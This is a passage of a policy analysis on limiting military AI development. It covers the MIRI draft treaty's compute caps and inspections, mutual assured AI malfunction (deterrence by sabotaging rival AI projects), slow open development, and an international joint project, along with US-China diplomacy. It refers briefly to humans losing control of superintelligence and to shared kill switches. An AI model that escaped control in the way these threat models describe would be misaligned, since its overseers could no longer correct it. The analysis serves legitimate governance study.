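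A state could honour everything in the table and still secretly train the most powerful model it could afford.

### Why limits on use come first

Promises about how AI is used are easy to make and to abandon. A state that promises human control keeps its chips, models and researchers, and can drop the promise within a day if war breaks out. Making up for a two-year halt in training would take longer.

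The earlier reasoning about trust shows how much this matters. Suppose that keeping a promise leaves a state G better off than breaking it if its rival also keeps it, and L worse off if the rival breaks it. The state should keep the promise if the chance that its rival does so exceeds

L / (G + L).

For incident warnings, G might be 2 and L only 0.5, since a state that warns a rival and gets no warnings in return loses little more than some embarrassment. It then needs to be 20% confident that the rival will keep its promise. For a halt to frontier training, G might be 6 but L might be 18, because a rival that cheats could gain a military lead. The state then needs to be 75% confident. These numbers are invented, but they show how two governments can agree to share warnings and fail to agree on a halt, even though the halt would be more valuable.

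Governments also tend to promise what they already want to do. Generals do not want software to start a war without their involvement, and no government wants its rival to mistake an accident for an attack. In his CNBC interview, Bessent similarly separated the rule on human involvement from the competition for AI supremacy. A limit on development would be part of that competition, because it could preserve the American lead or give China time to catch up.

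Governments promise human approval of strikes more readily than limits on training, partly because of inspections. Verifying a limit on training means letting in foreigners or their equipment. Nobody asks for inspectors to verify that a human approved a strike, because there is no practical way to check. The promises that governments make most readily are therefore also among the easiest to break unnoticed.

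### A beginning or a ceiling

Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the most realistic first goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Cold War history gives them some support. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August and limited their missiles in 1972. But the hotline did not cause these treaties, and AI could change a great deal in nine years, the time between the hotline agreement and the missile limits.

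Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, is less hopeful. According to VOA, he told a panel that September's limited results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries will allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would leave it behind. Chan similarly told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is “very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future”. He thinks Trump agreed to talk partly out of confidence that the United States is ahead. In that case, the talks could suffer if China caught up.

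McGuire spoke before Shenzhen. If Bessent is right, the leaders went further there than in September by discussing military decisions, which is some evidence against a fixed limit on what they can agree. However, governments give up less in an unwritten understanding than in a written one, and Stan reports that Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, insisted after the September summit that dialogue must not “drift toward global governance”.

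A channel can also fail when it is most needed. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an AI incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but only if both sides trust it to protect sensitive information.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing there without giving up any chips.

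## What arrangements between states could bind their own programmes?

No agreement between governments yet limits how powerful a model an army may train. Researchers have proposed three ways to set such a limit: a treaty that caps training for everyone, mutual threats to sabotage any project that goes too far, and development that is open to rivals or shared with them. Any of the three would have to cover armies and intelligence services, and give a state that wanted to leave a strong reason to stay.

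### A treaty that halts large training runs

Researchers at MIRI have written the most detailed treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has 15 articles and a commentary. They believe developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, for decades if necessary. Scher and colleagues' 2026 conference version keeps the same limits.

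The draft limits compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

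Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2024, so nobody could train a model with that much compute again without a special exception. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

Other proposals allow far more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four give figures, and the absolute limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A low limit leaves more room for error if algorithms improve, but it is easier to break in secret. The hypothetical site with 10,000 hidden H100s could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in three days but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷.

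Scher and his co-authors therefore want to monitor much smaller groups of chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and open it to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger one. Inspectors would continuously check what the declared chips were doing, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had confirmed its destruction.

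The treaty would also ban some research, including work on making general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train. The MIRI team uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. A single invention can also cut it suddenly, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did by about sevenfold. If such research continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Companies could still develop AI for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis, and former frontier labs could keep serving their existing models, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out.

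### What the treaty would mean for armies

Each government would promise to stay within the limits itself and to stop companies from exceeding them. The draft contains no national security exemption, so an army laboratory would face the same limits as OpenAI. It also treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if an army claims that it only wanted a better translation program.

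As a concession to armies, Article VII allows inspections of sensitive sites to rely more on automated monitoring and give foreigners less access. Scher and colleagues expect some military and intelligence agencies to want no monitoring at all, but insist that somebody must still verify what the agencies' data centres do. They leave the method to negotiators and concede that other countries might consider special treatment unfair.

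Armies could also keep using and adapting the models they already have. The fine-tuning behind ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot, took less than a thousandth of the compute that would require approval. This should make the treaty easier for generals to accept, but limits on training would not be enough if existing models are dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers the case in which developers have created catastrophically dangerous systems before a halt begins. Governments would then also have to monitor how models are used, either by looking for forbidden tasks or by ensuring that chips run only approved models. An intelligence agency would probably resist this more than a limit on training, because inspectors would see its daily work.

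### Enforcement, withdrawal and outsiders

The United States and China would run the draft treaty through an Executive Council, in which every active decision needs the consent of both. The council could order an inspection of a suspicious site at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own military base, or a ruling that it had broken the treaty, so the draft is weakest against the two states with the most capable programmes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a suspected state cannot block an inspection by itself.

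The draft partly makes up for this by allowing force. Members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to act proportionately, explain itself publicly and stop once the danger was over. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft would not require a Security Council vote first, so one great power could act against the other despite the veto.

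A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its nuclear facilities intact, and the clause is meant to prevent a repeat. Because a great power could refuse to comply, the MIRI team also mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related arrangement in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Governments might accept this for commercial data centres, but an army that relied on such chips in war would give its enemy a way to turn them off.

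Members would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that never joined, and could also use force against them. Scher and colleagues consider this necessary because a halt by the United States and China alone would probably last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. They expect a better understanding of the risks, along with American and Chinese influence, to lead other countries to join, and suggest that access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could be a further incentive. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but few states recognise it, so it could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

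Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep to a halt, because armies want the capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking. They argue that without verification and the threat of force, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and do the same. The MIRI draft provides for both, so this objection applies better to voluntary pauses. The draft acknowledges that neither the US nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign. It suggests starting with joint declarations and secure channels, then adding advance notice of large training runs, and only later binding limits. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles one of these early steps.

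Inspections and force could deter cheating, but generals would still want better models. That would change only if leaders believed such models would endanger the army that built them. Even then, some might object to a treaty under which governments track researchers and decide what they may study. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse for freedom, because it could put perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

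### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think restraint can begin without a treaty. They argue that a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. Rivals would have reason to do so whether or not they thought the state could control its AI, because a controlled superintelligence could be used against them and an uncontrolled one would threaten everybody. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

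The possible responses form a ladder:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read developers' messages and enter their devices and buildings.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders steal model weights, spoil a training run without anyone noticing, or make chips fail more often.
3. **Overt cyberattacks.** The attacker deletes code, or shuts down a data centre or its power plant.
4. **Physical attacks.** Missiles or other weapons hit the data centre or its power supply.
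5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker strikes many data centres or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

According to the paper, physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, but a state probably couldn't defend against them. Building a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction.

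MAIM needs no law to apply to military programmes, because a rival can threaten an army's data centre as well as a company's. There is also no treaty for either state to leave. But the evidence in "Superintelligence Strategy" that spying is easy comes from companies. The paper argues that at most of them, a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to let spies in. A classified project on an isolated network would be harder to enter, but not impossible. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 although the plant's control systems had no internet connection.

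The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that states cannot easily observe how close a rival is to superintelligence. They can count chips and buildings, but a better algorithm can make a model much more capable without changing either. A government might therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

Some invented numbers show how often the second mistake could happen. Suppose 5% of a rival's large AI projects are dangerous, and that spies flag 80% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 40 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones, so an attack on a flagged project would hit a harmless one about seven times out of ten.

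Faster AI research would make the problem worse. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that if AI took over the research and made it only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into one year. A report that took a month to reach the president would then be as out of date as a ten-month-old report is today.

MAIM's proponents reply in part that states need not rely on spies. A state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and the other side has a reason to accept them because it wants to protect its ordinary data centres. They also hope that AI systems could inspect code on site and report only whether a project broke the rules. If inspections reduced false alarms from 10% to 1%, about 80% of the flagged projects in the example would be dangerous. This answers much of Arnold's objection but gives up MAIM's main advantage, because a deterrent that depends on inspections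 needs much of the same equipment and consent as a treaty.

Escalation is at least as serious a problem. A nuclear power might treat a strike on its data centre as the start of a war, especially if the computers there, like El Capitan, also supported its nuclear arsenal. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after it has been attacked, but MAIM may require a leader to attack first, based on a forecast of what a rival's software will soon be able to do.

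Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to reduce this danger. Rivals should make clear in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They should also develop better cyberattacks to avoid using missiles, and build data centres far from cities. Hendrycks and colleagues also want rivals to reach understandings not to fortify data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's missiles.

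These steps would help most if the danger came from misunderstanding, but a government that understood exactly what its rival had done might still retaliate. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the case is weak evidence of how China or the United States would react. The standoff is also not meant to last for decades. Under the proposal, states could use the time to develop verification and eventually reduce the need for sabotage.

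### Plan A: slower development in the open

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a deal that lets AI keep improving, but slowly. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and continue in 2040. The AI Futures Project expects that without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in that world in 2030.

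Under Plan A, developers train models only in audited data centres. A body called the Consortium tries to get most of the improvement from larger training runs rather than better algorithms. Developers also make their research public, a policy called total research transparency. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for this policy because people could learn which developments are dangerous and stop pursuing them. The blog describes the plan as an arms control deal that would free each country from worrying that the other was cutting corners.

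An army could therefore take part in frontier development only where its rival could watch. Training a large model anywhere else would amount to a covert programme. Taken literally, total transparency would also require the army to publish its AI research, which most governments would find harder to accept than counting chips.

A state that left an agreement would lose the other side's restraint. Whether that deters it depends on how much time the other side would have to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stopped and the follower secretly continued, the follower would take 12 months to catch up. It would take longer than six because the follower initially makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes.

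During a pause, both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later goes faster. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, and after two years the follower could catch up in less than six months. The leader would need more and more monitoring to notice a secret project in time. After about 19 months, the monitoring would cost more than cooperation was worth, but Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to nearly 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries instead made verified commitments to more safety research, cooperation could last about 25 months.

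Gan takes several inputs from the AI Futures Project and assumes others, so the exact number of months means little. The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers, because the danger keeps growing during a pause in training if each side keeps accumulating chips. Limiting chip production would slow that growth, and the MIRI draft would let its council impose such limits.

Openness would also let a covert programme use every published algorithm on hidden chips while revealing nothing itself. The scenario predicts that algorithms will leak anyway, which is why it proposes slowing their improvement. It adds that some advances are hard to copy. A new model design can be described in a paper, but a small covert programme would struggle to use a huge library of training tasks, software designed around particular chips, or methods that work only with a lot of compute.

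The strength of this answer depends on how much the Consortium can slow algorithmic progress. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a programme with a fixed number of hidden chips could do 243 times as much with them after five years. At 1.3 times a year, it could do less than four times as much. When progress is slow, a cheat gains little from published algorithms, and the other side learns from them too. But fast progress could make a small covert programme dangerous even if inspectors had found nearly all the chips. The MIRI team would ban much algorithmic research for that reason, while the AI Futures Project wants to keep it visible and slow.

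### One project for the world

Governments could also put all frontier development into one international project. The idea goes back to 1946, when the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous nuclear plants. The authority would have spread the plants over several countries, so that no state could gain a monopoly by seizing those on its own soil. The Baruch Plan built on the report and added that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto and to letting the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working.

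In 2023 Jason Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which only a multinational consortium would be allowed to develop the most advanced models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such plans face some of the same obstacles as international control of atomic energy. It suggests bringing Chinese experts into existing AI safety forums as an early step.

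A joint project would bind armies directly, because no national programme could train a frontier model. Members would have less reason to race if they all had access to the project's models. But they would have to decide what their armies could do with those models, since any government that took a copy of the weights could adapt them for military use. The host country could also seize the data centre. Spreading the chips over several countries, as the 1946 report proposed for nuclear plants, would make a seizure less useful if no country had enough chips to continue the project alone.

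Members would also have to keep the project from becoming the world's most powerful organisation with no one able to restrain it. Scher and colleagues treat a monitored global project as one possible condition for ending a halt, so a joint project could follow a treaty rather than replace it.

### Trust, speed and the smaller states

The table sums up how the proposals differ. The entries are rough judgments.

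| | Treaty limits | Deterrence by sabotage | Open or joint development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust needed | Little in promises, a great deal in inspections | Least, but each side must expect the other to act rationally | Most, because rivals work together or share research |
| Intrusion | High: inspectors at all larger clusters, and checks on researchers | Unwanted spying, or inspections under threat | High: audited data centres and published research, or a shared laboratory |
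| Speed | Years to negotiate, then 120 days to bring chips under monitoring | The authors think it already operates | Years; Plan A's deal comes in 2029 |
| Smaller states | Monitored access to chips, but little say | Little power to deter, and possible loss of access to chips | Access to published research, or a share in a joint project if the great powers agree |

Smaller states would have little influence under any of these plans. France could not credibly threaten to disable an American or Chinese project, although it would suffer if one escaped control. The MIRI draft gives France no seat on the initial council, but the draft is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because the two leading powers would accept the same limits on training as everyone else. A small state might prefer such a treaty to a race it cannot win. It would still have to trust Washington and Beijing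 not to relax the rules for themselves, since together they could amend the treaty without its consent.

The plans also rest on different beliefs about AI. The MIRI draft makes most sense to a government that thinks nobody could control superintelligence, because one that expects to control it would be giving up a decisive weapon. Plan A also assumes that a race is very dangerous, but that people can learn to build superintelligence safely if they have enough time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control under current conditions, according to a summary of his interview in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

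Deterrence can work with less agreement about the danger. A government confident that AI will obey its owner still has reason to sabotage a rival's superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate others. Trump's claim that “whoever wins AI wins” is closer to this view. A leader who believes that has a strong motive to stop a rival from winning, but little reason to halt his own programme unless he also fears losing control of it or expects the rival to attack it. A government that regards AI as an ordinary technology would have little reason to risk a war over a data centre, or to let foreign inspectors into its own data centres.
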